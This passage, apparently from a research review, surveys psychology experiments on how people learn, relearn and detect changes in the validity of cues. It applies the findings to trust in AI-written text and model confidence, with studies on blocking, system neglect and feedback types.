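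Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if the wording matched the models' internal probabilities. They kept only the judgments from the second experiment in which a participant saw "not sure" with a low probability, "somewhat sure" with a medium one or "sure" with a high one. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The simulation may understate the benefit, because the wording was unrelated to accuracy over the whole session and participants had no chance to learn to rely on it.

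However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better option, such as looking it up, asking an expert or leaving the question open.

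Calibrated numbers don't automatically change decisions either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people a program's rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the average gap between the program's stated probabilities and the actual frequency of rain from about 9 percentage points to 1, but did not by itself make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely.

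Decisions correlated more strongly with the forecasts when the program also corrected for the way people read probabilities, both for rain and in a second task about approving loans. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If they treat 90% as about 80%, the program can display 90% when the real chance is 80%. But anyone who takes the displayed number literally will be misled. People's ratings of their trust in the program hardly differed between versions, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

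## How quickly people relearn cue weights in experiments

A user who trusts long, confident answers may trust them less after finding out that some were wrong. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how many cases such a change takes. In their experiments, people predict an outcome from several imperfect cues and usually see the right answer after each prediction.

### A learning experiment, trial by trial

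In a 1965 experiment by Todd and Hammond, which Holzworth summarizes, students estimated a number for each of a series of cards. Each card showed a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge. The cues were the size of the circle and the positions of the line and the pointer. After each estimate, some students learned the correct number, which was printed on the back of the card.

*Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?* describes a newer version, in which participants predict whether an art critic will give a picture a high or a low rating. The pictures vary in background colour, orientation, dot colour and number of dots, which makes 16 combinations, each with its own probability of a high rating. If that probability is .85, the computer still gives a low rating 15% of the time. So a participant can't tell from one surprising rating whether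 their belief about the colours was wrong or the rating was an exception.

People learn these tasks reasonably well. In one of two 1965 studies by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 57 people judged 200 cases with three cues. Their predictions correlated with the outcome at about .73, compared with .83 for the best possible weighting. They gave the cues weights of about .41, .33 and .21, compared with ideal weights of .50, .33 and .17. The three weights were clearly distinct after 40 trials.

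### The error-correction rule

A simple rule describes how a person could learn such weights. After each case, the weight of every cue changes as follows:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − prediction) × cue value

The prediction is the sum of the cue values, each multiplied by its weight. The learning rate determines how much the weights change in response to the error (outcome minus prediction). Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a version of this rule in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals.

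Suppose an employer rates freelancers' work on a scale where 0 is average, and gives a polished letter a weight of .6. Language models now polish every letter, so the cue value is always 1 and people with polished letters do average work. With a learning rate of .1, the first average hire produces an error of −.6, which lowers the weight by .06 to .54. The next lowers it to about .49. Each case removes a tenth of the remaining weight, which halves in about 7 cases and falls to a tenth of its original value in 22. These counts include only cases in which the employer finds out how good the work was.

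If the polish cue reverses, so that people with polished letters do work .6 below average, its weight passes zero after about 7 cases and reaches −.48 after 22.

Real outcomes vary, so these figures are averages. A learning rate of .5 would halve the weight after a single case, but the employer would overreact to good and bad luck. If the quality of work has a standard deviation of 1, the weight of a useless cue will keep varying around zero, with a standard deviation of .23 at a learning rate of .1 and .58 at a rate of .5. So even a slow learner will keep giving a useless cue some weight. This fits a 1973 experiment by Castellan with 595 students, in which irrelevant cues still reduced accuracy somewhat after 400 trials.

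An ideal learner would raise its learning rate after a change and then lower it again. The 96 participants in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* adjusted their rates this way, so assuming a constant rate is a simplification.

### How an established cue blocks a better one

Because the prediction combines all the cues, an established cue that already predicts the outcome well leaves little error from which to learn about a new one. Psychologists call this blocking. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the late 1960s with rats, which learned little about a light that came on before a shock if they had already learned that a noise predicted it.

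Suppose an employer considers only applicants with polished letters, and 80% of them have turned out to be able. If an able hire counts as 1 and any other as 0, polish has a weight of .8. The employer then starts asking for a work sample, which identifies able applicants perfectly, and hires only people with good samples, so every hire is able. Because polish already predicts .8, the error is only .2, and the correction is split equally between the two cues. Polish ends up with a weight of .9 and the work sample with .1, even though the sample is a much better cue.

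An employer who also tried people with poor samples would see them fail despite their polished letters, and would eventually learn the correct weights of 0 for polish and 1 for the sample. But with a learning rate of .1, the sample would take about 70 cases to reach half its correct weight, compared with about 17 if the employer had started with no trust in polish.

Cues that people learn at the same time also compete. In Eimas's 1969 study of 270 children, the more relevant cues there were, the less the children learned about each one.

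A failed cue may make its replacement harder to learn for another reason. Griffiths, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Outcome predictability biases learning* that people are slower to learn new cues to an outcome that was previously unpredictable. An employer who has recently been unable to predict which hires would do well may therefore be slow to notice a cue that works.

### What happens when validities change

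Peterson, Hammond and Summers tested relearning directly in their other 1965 study. Each of 29 nurses judged 200 cases with three cues and learned the right answer after each one. For the first 100 cases, the correct weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They then changed without warning to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The nurses' weights were in the right order within the first 20 trials. After the change, they were not in the right order until the third block of 20.

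The nurses may have learned just as fast the second time. Someone who starts with no weights gets the order right as soon as the weights begin to grow. After the change, the order could not be right until the formerly best cue had lost half its weight and the formerly useless one had gained half of its new weight. Under the error-correction rule, with uncorrelated cues on a standard scale, reaching that point in 30 to 50 trials implies a learning rate of about .02. At that rate, a useless cue takes about 34 cases to lose half its weight and 114 to lose nine tenths, so the earlier figures of 7 and 22 may be too low.

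Summers (1969) gave 120 students a task with three cues, then changed which cues mattered, the rule relating them to the outcome, or both. The type of change affected how far accuracy fell at first and how quickly it recovered. In the earlier examples, tailoring that no longer predicts ability resembles a change of cues, while complex prose that now goes with weaker papers resembles a change of rule.

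People seem to notice a cue getting worse sooner than they notice it getting better. Brehmer and Lindberg (1972) varied how noisy the relationship was between a single cue and the outcome, and found that students responded faster when the noise increased than when it decreased. This is probably because a worsening cue causes surprising errors, while an improving one just causes fewer errors. The finding is mildly encouraging, since generative AI has mostly weakened cues. But language models can also change the average relationship between a cue and the outcome, rather than only adding noise to it.

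People can respond faster to a change in a cue's validity and still not adjust fully. In 1973, Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha changed the validity of a single cue from .895 to .634 for some of their 180 students, and from .634 to .895 for others. Before the change, both groups' use of the cue matched its validity. Afterwards, students relied on the cue too much if its validity had fallen and too little if it had risen.

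A cue's validity can also change gradually, as may happen with tailoring when more applicants adopt AI each month. *Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) reports three experiments in which people responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, with no sign that they adapted to the two in fundamentally different ways. In contrast, *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* reports that people adapted their learning to the kind of change. Its participants only had to predict where a beam would appear next, which may have made it easier to see how the environment was changing than in a task with several cues.

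Speekenbrink and Shanks also tested whether people remember similar past cases or learn a general relationship between cues and outcomes. Their third experiment, designed to separate these possibilities, supported learning a general relationship. That should help with relearning, because what an employer learns about polished letters from web designers would then affect how the employer reads polished letters from translators. Some participants also showed competition between cues.

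### Reversed cues and prior expectations

People learn positive and negative relationships differently, although the error-correction rule treats them alike. Brehmer (1973) found that students learned positive relationships between a cue and an outcome faster than negative ones. In a 1968 study by Naylor and Clark, each student spent 200 trials learning to use one cue with a validity between −.80 and +.80. Relative to the cue's validity, students tended to rely too much on a positive cue and too little on a negative one. They seem to have expected the outcome to rise with the cue.

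Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*, used a game to study how people learn cue validity. Two computer players distributed tokens among three boxes, and 107 students tried to guess the overall winner after looking into one box. Only one of the boxes was useful. For half of the students, the player with more tokens in that box usually won, and for the rest, the player with fewer tokens did. The box was equally informative in both versions, but students in the second version chose it less often when it predicted the winner 95% or 100% of the time, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

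Noise had a larger effect. When the useful box was right 75% or 85% of the time, students chose it only a little more often after 400 trials than at the start, even in the more intuitive version. Many cues in everyday life are less reliable than that.

People have stronger expectations about cues they already know. In *The influence of social cues in learning and decision-making over time*, Perez, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2026) had 558 young adults choose cards from four decks. Two decks made money in the long run, and the other two had larger individual wins but lost money overall. One version of the task put trustworthy-looking faces on the good decks and untrustworthy-looking faces on the bad ones, another reversed the pairing, and a third had no faces. Of the 380 people who saw faces, 317 chose their first card from a deck with a trustworthy-looking face. The table shows how often participants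 chose a good deck.

| Version | Cards 1–20 | Cards 21–40 | Cards 41–60 | Cards 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faces | 41% | 42% | 49% | 57% |
| Trustworthy faces on good decks | 43% | 43% | 50% | 52% |
| Trustworthy faces on bad decks | 32% | 39% | 45% | 48% |

People who saw misleading faces improved by 16 percentage points, about as much as those who saw no faces. They were still behind after 80 cards because they had started behind. In terms of the error-correction rule, the misleading faces worsened their starting weights but did not noticeably lower their learning rate.

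Participants who saw helpful faces improved least. Perez and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on their first impressions and paid less attention to the payouts. A valid cue could thus make people slower to learn from outcomes, although by the last block this group's results did not differ reliably from those of participants who saw no faces.

Scholten also found a lasting disadvantage in *The True Nature of the Congruence-Incongruence Effect and Varying Learning Trajectories*. Participants used four faces to predict whether the outcome would be "truth" or "lie". When trustworthy-looking faces predicted lies, people were less accurate and took longer to settle on good weights.

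Telling people a cue's validity may not be enough to overcome their expectations. In a 1971 study by Miller, 444 people predicted students' examination results from a mid-term test (correlation +.48), an essay (−.32) and a test of coolness in examinations (+.18). Miller told everyone these correlations but gave some participants false labels for the cues. People were less accurate when the labels made the correlations seem implausible, except for a group of 49 statisticians, who were apparently willing to believe the numbers.

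### Routines that persist

People may keep using a familiar method after it stops being the best one. In a 2006 experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, participants chose which of three companies' shares would pay the most. They could buy information on four cues for each company, and each item cost 4% of the payoff. One environment favoured take-the-best, which means deciding by the most valid cue that separates the options, and the other favoured weighing several cues. After 80 choices, half the participants moved to the other environment for another 80.

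In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) reanalysed the data to find which strategy best matched each person's choices. The table shows how many people used the better strategy in the second half.

| Better strategy in the second half | Environment stayed the same | Environment had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing several cues | 70% | 27% |
| Take-the-best | 77% | 65% |

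Most people who had got used to take-the-best kept using it when weighing several cues would have paid more. Switching from weighing several cues to take-the-best seems to have been easier, but that result depends on the method of analysis. Bröder and Schiffer, who allowed for more ways of weighing cues, did not find that people made this switch either. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reports that half of the participants whose environment changed received a hint about the change, and that the hint made little difference.

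Rieskamp explains such routines with a theory in which people choose a strategy in proportion to the total reward it has brought them. Suppose an employer has earned 90 points by trusting polished letters and 10 by using work samples. The employer will then use work samples 10% of the time. If polished letters now earn nothing and each use of a work sample earns one point, the employer will need about 280 cases on average to become equally likely to use either. With half as much experience of each strategy (45 points and 5), it would take about 140. The employer is slow to learn how good work samples are because, out of habit, they seldom try them.

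Rieskamp's theory and the error-correction rule predict different effects of long experience. In Rieskamp's theory, every success strengthens the habit, whereas under the error-correction rule with a constant rate, further practice doesn't make a weight harder to change once it has settled. The difference matters because people have trusted polished writing for decades.

The evidence is mixed. Dudycha and colleagues found that neither the number of trials before the validity changed nor information about the change had a systematic effect on how people adapted. But even the longest practice in a laboratory is short compared with decades of reading letters. Bröder and Schiffer's participants adapted faster than Rieskamp's theory predicted. In a simulation of the theory, weighing several cues became the more likely choice only about 100 trials after the end of the experiment. Rieskamp therefore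 considered adding forgetting to the theory, so that old successes would count for less.

### Fast reweighting in speech

Listeners can change cue weights within minutes, without anyone telling them the right answers. English speakers distinguish "bear" from "pear" mainly by voice onset time, the delay between when the consonant is released and when the vocal cords start vibrating. Pitch at the start of the vowel is a weaker cue, and a higher pitch suggests "pear".

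*Modeling cue re-weighting in dimension-based statistical learning* (Lu and Xie, 2024) describes a 2011 experiment by Idemaru and Holt that changed the relationship between voice onset time and pitch. Listeners heard 100 artificial words in which the two cues went together as usual, then 100 in which pitch was always in the middle range, and then 100 in which high pitch went with "b" and low pitch with "p". Throughout, they also heard occasional test words with an ambiguous voice onset time, which they could identify only by pitch.

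In the first two stages, people heard "p" more often in high-pitched test words. In the third, this difference largely disappeared. Since the test words were spread over the whole stage, listeners must have changed their weights well before it ended.

Listeners may have needed as many words as the nurses needed trials, but each word takes only a moment. Listeners could also identify most words from voice onset time, so the stronger cue gave them an immediate answer to check the weaker one against. A programmer who runs every piece of AI-written code has a similar check, but someone reading an AI's summary of a legal judgment usually doesn't.

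The listeners kept using pitch after the second stage, in which it had carried no information. Pitch was never clearly high or low in that stage, so they had no chance to learn that it would mislead them. In the third stage they stopped short of reversing the cue, never taking low pitch as a sign of "p". A lifetime of English may have limited how much 100 unusual words could change their use of pitch.

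Lu and Xie found that the error-correction rule reproduced this pattern when weights carried over from one stage to the next. When the rule started afresh at each stage, it wrongly predicted that listeners would reverse the cue. A Bayesian model that treats past experience as a certain number of earlier cases also fitted the pattern.

The two models can differ greatly in how long it takes to finish relearning. If someone's past experience counts as 100 cases, then in the Bayesian model their estimate of an average moves halfway to its new value after 100 new cases and nine tenths of the way after 900. With a constant learning rate, moving nine tenths of the way takes only a little over three times as long as moving halfway. The response to tailoring on Freelancer.com was quick at first and then incomplete, which looks more like the Bayesian pattern, although a minority of employers who never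 adjusted would produce the same result.

### From trials to weeks

These trial counts can't be converted directly into weeks or months, because people check outcomes at very different rates. At a learning rate of .02, halving the weight of a useless cue would take almost three years for an employer who hires once a month, but two days for a programmer who tests 20 AI answers a day. Time on its own doesn't seem to reduce the weight people give a cue. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) tested 144 students up to a week after they had learned how a cue predicted an outcome, and found no sign of forgetting. An employer who stops hiring for a while may therefore come back with the same weights.

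Most of these experiments also make learning easier than it is in ordinary life. Participants know there is something to learn, are shown a handful of cues and get the answer within seconds. An employer must first think of cues that might predict how good someone's work will be, and may then wait weeks to find out.

Daily life can make relearning easier in other ways. In most experiments, several cues vary at once between trials. *How people learn about causal influence when there are many possible causes* found that people were better at identifying which cues mattered when only one changed at a time. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice, once with web search and once without, is changing only one cue.

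People also learn from one another, which may be why employers on Freelancer.com started to discount tailored letters so soon. Few of them made enough hires to relearn the cue by trial and error, even at a learning rate of .1.

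## How people notice that a cue has changed

Suppose an employer hires a freelancer because of a polished letter and the work turns out badly. Polish may have stopped predicting ability, in which case the employer should trust it less. But even a good cue is sometimes wrong, and an employer who dropped a cue after every bad hire would keep discarding ones that still work. With a constant learning rate, the error-correction rule adjusts by the same share of the error in either case. People do seem to distinguish the two cases, though imperfectly.

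### How much a failure proves

Suppose polish once identified able freelancers correctly 80% of the time, and language models have reduced its accuracy to 50%. The chance of a wrong prediction has then risen from 20% to 50%, so each wrong prediction multiplies the odds that the cue has changed by .5 / .2 = 2.5, which is called the likelihood ratio. Each correct prediction lowers the odds, multiplying them by .5 / .8 = .625, because correct predictions were more common before the change.

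An employer might start with a 1% suspicion that polish has stopped working, which is odds of 1 to 99. One bad hire raises the suspicion to about 2.5%, and five in a row raise it to almost 50%. But a useless cue is still right half the time, and each good hire lowers the suspicion again. A bad hire adds .92 to the natural logarithm of the odds and a good hire subtracts .47, so after the change the logarithm rises by an average of .22 per hire. It has to rise by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) to reach even odds, which takes about 21 hires with known outcomes on average.

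If the cue's accuracy drops only to 70%, a failure multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a success multiplies them by .875. The average case adds .028 to the log odds, so the employer needs about 163 cases. The table also includes a cue that reverses and one that was very reliable before it failed.

| Cue's accuracy before and after | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Likelihood ratio of a success | Cases needed from a 1% suspicion | Cases needed from a 10% suspicion |
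|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 50% | 10 | .53 | 6 | 3 |
| 80% to 20% | 4 | .25 | 6 | 3 |
| 80% to 50% | 2.5 | .63 | 21 | 10 |
| 80% to 70% | 1.5 | .88 | 163 | 78 |

A slow decline in accuracy can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. An employer who hires once a month would need more than 13 years to collect 163 cases. The smaller drop also causes more mistakes before anyone notices it. It leads to about 16 extra bad predictions over 163 cases, compared with 6 over 21 cases when accuracy falls to 50%.

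People notice sooner that a cue has changed if it used to be very reliable, because its failures are more surprising. *Learning to Represent a Multi-Context Environment*, a review by Qian, Jaeger and Aslin (2012), describes a similar pattern in animals. When a reward stops coming, animals give up sooner if it used to come almost every time than if it came only occasionally.

An employer who starts with a 10% suspicion that the cue has stopped working needs half as many cases to reach even odds as one who starts at 1%, but is more likely to have a false alarm. If the cue still works, the chance that bad luck ever brings an employer to even odds is at most about 1% for one who started at 1%, and up to 11% for one who started at 10%. News about ChatGPT may have raised employers' initial suspicion on Freelancer.com.

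An experiment with made-up languages shows how much such a warning can matter. As Qian and colleagues describe it, people who heard two languages in a row, with nothing to mark the switch, learned only the first. When the researchers told people that there would be two languages and put a 30-second pause between them, people learned both. The researchers added the warning and the pause together, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

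Even without a warning, people may think a change is more likely than the 1% in the example. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* describes earlier findings that people tend to assume abrupt, unannounced changes even when nothing is changing.

The calculation also assumes that the employer knows the cue's old and new accuracy, which few people do. Qian and colleagues point out that a prediction error suggests a change only if the person had a good idea of what to expect. Someone who never knew how often a chatbot was right will struggle to notice that it has become worse.

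### Learning more after a surprise

In 2010, Matthew Nassar and colleagues published an experiment that measured how much people learned from each new observation. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) reprints the study. Thirty people did one or both versions of a task in which they predicted the next number in a series, between 0 and 300. The numbers varied around an average that stayed the same for about 25 trials and then jumped without warning. After seeing each number, participants moved their prediction some fraction of the way towards it, and that fraction was their learning rate for the trial.

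The researchers compared participants with a simplified Bayesian model, whose learning rate is:

learning rate = p + (1 − p) / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability that the average has just jumped, and n is the number of earlier observations that the learner still considers relevant. If the average has jumped, only the newest number is relevant, so the learning rate should be 1. Otherwise the newest number is one of n + 1 relevant observations and should get an equal share of the weight, 1/(n + 1).

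In the model, 19 relevant observations and no sign of a jump give a learning rate of 1/20, or .05. If the next number makes a jump 90% likely, the learning rate rises to .905. Only about three observations then count as relevant, so the next learning rate is still about .26, even if the following number is unremarkable. Surprise raises the learning rate immediately, uncertainty keeps it high for a while, and a run of consistent observations lowers it again.

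How surprising an error is depends on the noise. If the numbers usually fall within 5 of the average, an error of 30 means that a jump is almost certain under the model. If they usually fall within 35, the same error means that the probability of a jump is about 2%.

Participants behaved broadly like the model. They learned more from errors that were large relative to the noise, and their learning rates stayed elevated for many trials after a jump. But the correlation between relative error and learning rate was only .15, and a version of the model that gave surprise less weight matched their predictions more closely. People also differed greatly, with average learning rates ranging from .07 to .71, so two employers could draw very different conclusions from the same bad hire. Nassar attributes these differences to different expectations about how often the average would jump.

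*Consistency within change*, a later study with 219 participants, had two sessions. In both, it found the same sharp rise in learning after a change, followed by a decline within a few trials.

Surprise should not always increase learning. If a good freelancer delivers poor work because of a family emergency, the employer learns little about the next freelancer. In the experiment reported in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, participants placed a shield to block cannonballs. In one condition, a shot far from the others meant the cannon had changed its aim, and participants moved the shield. In the other, such shots were one-offs, and they left the shield where it was.

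### When outcomes are only right or wrong

Change is easier to detect in these tasks than it usually is when judging a cue. People can detect a jump from a single number far from the average, but they can learn little from one wrong chatbot answer about how often the chatbot is wrong. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, the same 96 people did both kinds of task. In one, they tracked a hidden person's position from where snowballs landed. In the other, they estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from a series of blue and yellow results.

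Participants' learning rate jumped to nearly 1 at the first snowball after the hidden person moved. When the wheel's proportions changed, the learning rate rose slowly and was still elevated at the eighth result. Both patterns closely matched those of an ideal learner, so the slower response to the wheel reflects how little information each result gives about the proportions. Participants' estimates correlated with the ideal learner's at .96 for positions and .80 for proportions.

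Learning a cue's accuracy from right and wrong predictions is more like the wheel task. Even a near-ideal learner will need several cases to respond fully to a change. Seeing how wrong a prediction was gives the learner more information than seeing only that it was wrong.

### Abrupt change and gradual drift

An ideal learner would also respond to errors differently depending on how the world changes. If it changes in rare jumps, small errors are probably noise, and the learner should respond strongly to large ones. If it drifts a little all the time, even small errors are evidence of change.

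In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt tested whether people distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones. Two groups of 30 people positioned a paddle on a ring to catch beams from a star. For one group, the average direction of the beams occasionally jumped, and for the other, it drifted from trial to trial. Participants' learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error when the direction jumped, and stayed more even when it drifted. A model that assumed jumps fitted better than one that assumed drift for all 30 people in the first group, but for only 3 of the 30 in the second.

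Participants could also choose a wider paddle, which caught more beams but earned fewer points per catch. On average, they kept the wide paddle for about ten trials when the beams became more scattered, but for only about two when the direction jumped. So they could distinguish a source that had become less predictable from one that had moved.

The study's reviewers questioned whether the learning rates show such sophisticated reasoning. Participants often left the paddle where it was after a small error, and those in the group with jumps moved it after only about 20% of the smallest errors. Suppose someone moves the paddle after 20% of small errors and all large ones, each time going half the distance to the latest beam. Their average learning rate will rise from .1 after small errors to .5 after large ones, even though they never estimate whether anything has changed.

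Reluctance to move probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the difference remained when the researchers excluded trials without a movement. But they had not compared participants with a fixed-rate learner that was equally reluctant to move, or fitted the models to individuals. One reviewer also suggested that some people might mix the two assumptions, and the researchers agreed to test these possibilities.

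The cue-learning experiments in *Learning in a changing environment* found no sign that people adapted differently to abrupt and gradual changes. This may be because the experimenters had told participants what kind of change to expect. Participants had good insight into what they had learned, so they were not simply unaware of the relationships between cues and outcomes.

Someone who expects abrupt changes will tend to dismiss the small errors that gradual change produces. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* reports that people were more sensitive to abrupt changes than to gradual ones. Their learning rate was low while errors were small and rose once an error passed a threshold, which rarely happened when the target changed gradually. A cue that loses validity gradually might never produce an error large enough to make people reconsider it.

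### System neglect

The right response to a failed prediction depends on how informative failures are and how often cues change. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) proposed that people pay too little attention to both, a tendency they call system neglect. People concentrate on the latest evidence because it is more noticeable than the process that produced it.

In their first experiment, 40 people watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time, from an urn with mostly red balls. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the computer had switched urns. They knew the proportions in the urns (60/40, 75/25 or 90/10) and the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%).

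A blue ball is like a failed prediction in the employer example. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, 3 or 9, depending on the urns. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has happened is 3% when the urns are least informative and switches are least likely, and 69% when the urns are most informative and switches are most likely.

Participants' responses varied too little between conditions. They underreacted most to blue balls when the urns were very different and switches were common. When the urns were similar and switches were rare, they underreacted less or overreacted. The typical response was too weak in 11 of the 12 conditions, so in this experiment system neglect mainly affected how much people underreacted. Overreaction was clearer in other experiments. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* reports that forecasters overreacted to their errors in stable environments and underreacted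 in unstable ones, and that their misjudgments hurt their performance more in the stable ones.

A programmer who runs every piece of AI-written code gets precise evidence about a system that any update may change, so system neglect would make the programmer too slow to notice a change. An employer who drops a long-reliable cue after two disappointing hires makes the opposite mistake. Outside the laboratory, people may not know how precise their evidence is or how often the system changes, so they have even less reason to adjust their response.

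Participants in the original experiment faced a new combination of urns and switch probability in each sequence, so they had little chance to get used to any one environment. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) therefore gave each of 240 students 20 sequences from just one of 12 environments, with 20 students per environment. After each sequence, the students learned whether and when the switch had happened.

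Practice helped only a little. Students' earnings relative to an ideal observer's improved reliably in just three environments. All three had 90/10 urns, with switch probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%. Overall, 55% of students improved, which is not clearly more than chance would produce. In the last four sequences, 40 of 48 comparisons between environments still showed the pattern that system neglect predicts.

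Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the lessons from one sequence applied to the next. For each sequence, they calculated how strongly a student should have reacted to blue and red balls to earn the most, and applied the same reactions to other sequences from that environment. With 90/10 urns and a 2% chance of a switch, the best reactions for one sequence earned an average of 76 cents on the others, close to the 80-cent maximum. With 75/25 urns and a 10% chance of a switch, the best reactions for another sequence earned an average of 22 cents on the others and sometimes lost as much as 64 cents, so a student who learned from that sequence could easily do worse on the next.

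Students improved more in environments with consistent lessons, even after the researchers allowed for how much room each student had to improve. But these were also mostly the environments where good strategies earned the most, and with only 12 environments, the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Looking for another cue

Surprise seems to help people find a better cue once they suspect that an old one has failed. Easdale, Le Pelley and Beesley (2019), in *The onset of uncertainty facilitates the learning of new associations*, showed people pairs of cues in which only one predicted the outcome. The useful cue was always right for some participants and only sometimes right for others. In a second stage, the relationships changed, and participants could resolve their uncertainty by learning about the previously useless cues.

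Participants whose uncertainty was new learned the new relationships faster than those who had been uncertain all along. Eye tracking showed that their attention to the cues also increased more. This fits Griffiths and colleagues' earlier finding that people are slower to learn new cues to an outcome that was previously unpredictable.

A longer first stage widened the difference between the groups. Long experience with a reliable cue may therefore make its failure more noticeable, although longer exposure to uncertainty could also have slowed the other group. If a cue fails gradually, people may never experience the sudden uncertainty that prompts them to look for another one.

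### Keeping the old rule

The error-correction rule overwrites old weights with new ones. Qian and colleagues argue that a sensible learner would instead store the old weights with the circumstances in which they worked. They give the example of a cafeteria manager who finds that students buy less milk on Friday mornings because many sleep in. The manager should order less for Fridays and keep the usual order for other days, rather than relearn the demand twice a week.

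The language experiment suggests that people can hold two sets of rules at once, since those who expected two languages learned the second without losing the first. In another experiment that Qian and colleagues cite, people learned separate rules when each language had its own speaker. These results don't show how readily people return to an old set of rules after months or years.

An employer could likewise keep trusting polish in letters that applicants write under supervision, without AI, and ignore it in letters that arrive online. This works only if the employer knows how each letter was written. When the setting doesn't reveal that, the employer has to judge it from the text, which the recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment could not do.

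## Which feedback makes relearning possible

Counts such as 22 or 114 cases include only those whose outcomes people learn. An employer who hires 20 freelancers and sees how well each one works gets what psychologists call outcome feedback. Someone could instead analyse the 20 results and tell the employer that polish had no relation to the quality of the work, while ratings from earlier jobs correlated with quality at .3. This is cognitive feedback, which can also include how strongly the employer has been relying on each cue.

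### Right answers or information about cues

Todd and Hammond compared the two kinds of feedback in their 1965 experiment with circles and pointers. As Holzworth summarizes it, one group of students saw the correct number after each card, another could compare their reliance on each cue with its validity, and a third received both. The 72 students learned more from the comparison than from the correct numbers, and adding the correct numbers to the comparison brought no further benefit.

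In another 1965 experiment, Newton asked people to predict school grades from four cues. Nobody saw the right answers, but five groups received their overall achievement score and varying amounts of information about the cues. The three groups that learned the cues' validities became significantly more accurate.

In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor concluded that cognitive feedback generally helps, and that the useful part is information about the environment. Information about the judge's own weights does not seem to improve performance. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win, then repeat the task a week later. Students who had received information about the environment did better than those who had received no feedback.

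People may gain little from being told how much weight they give each cue because they already know. In a 1973 experiment by Brehmer and Qvarnström, 60 students diagnosed a fictitious disease. They could accurately report how much they relied on each cue, but they couldn't work out the best weights from experience. An employer may likewise know that polished letters impress them without knowing what the letters predict.

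Feedback can also include an explanation with the right answer, an option between giving the answer alone and giving statistics. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* cites earlier experiments in which people learned categories better with such explanations.

### Knowing the weights and applying them

In 1972, Hammond and Summers proposed that good judgment requires both knowing the right weights and having control over their use. They argued that poor judgments often come from a lack of control. In the lens model equation, matching (G) reflects knowledge and consistency (Rs) reflects control.

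Outcome feedback can reduce control, because even the best weights produce many wrong predictions when the cues are imperfect. In the three-cue example, an employer with ideal weights and a consistency of .9 had an achievement of .63. If changing the weights after every disappointing hire lowers consistency to .7, achievement falls to .49, even if the weights are still right on average.

Hammond, Summers and Deane found in 1973, according to Holzworth, that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement in their task and made performance worse. They tested only 30 students. Other kinds of feedback can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis with 23,663 observations, found that feedback improved performance by .41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. It explains this mixed result by proposing that feedback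 redirects people's attention, sometimes away from the task and towards themselves. The analysis covers many kinds of performance, so its average is weak evidence about cue learning.

### When information about cues does not help

Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, found no benefit from cognitive feedback in a much larger experiment. In 300 trials, 972 students predicted whether an arrow would point left or right. The cues were a figure's shape and the direction of the bars inside it. Everyone saw the right answer each time, and most groups also received regular messages about the cues' validities, the weights students gave the cues, both, or their percentage of correct answers.

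In the last 100 trials, students who saw only the right answers were correct 74% of the time in one version of the task and 71% in the other. Students who also received the cues' validities scored 73% to 75% and 67% to 70%, respectively. Someone who always followed the better cue would have been right about 80% of the time, so there was room for improvement.

The messages may have failed because they gave each cue a weight between 0 and 1 without indicating its direction. Students could learn that the bars had a weight of .6 and still not know whether vertical bars meant left or right. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) supports this explanation. In its three experiments, additional feedback did help with either-or cues if it let participants infer each cue's direction. Telling users that an answer's length matters may therefore help little unless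 they also learn whether longer answers are more often right or wrong.

When the figure's shape was irrelevant, messages giving validities based on the latest trials did help students move towards the best strategy sooner, although the advantage disappeared by the end. Castellan concluded that people benefit from reminders that a cue is irrelevant, but that outcomes alone are enough if all the cues are useful.

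Studies of medical students have also conflicted. In a 1986 study by Wigton and colleagues, students diagnosed urinary tract infections more accurately if they had compared the weights they gave each cue with the correct ones than if they had only learned the diagnosis in each case. But in a 1992 study by Tape, Kripal and Wigton, 60 students used five risk factors to estimate heart patients' risk of death, and those who saw the correct probability after each case improved markedly. Those who received only cognitive feedback did no better than students who received no feedback.

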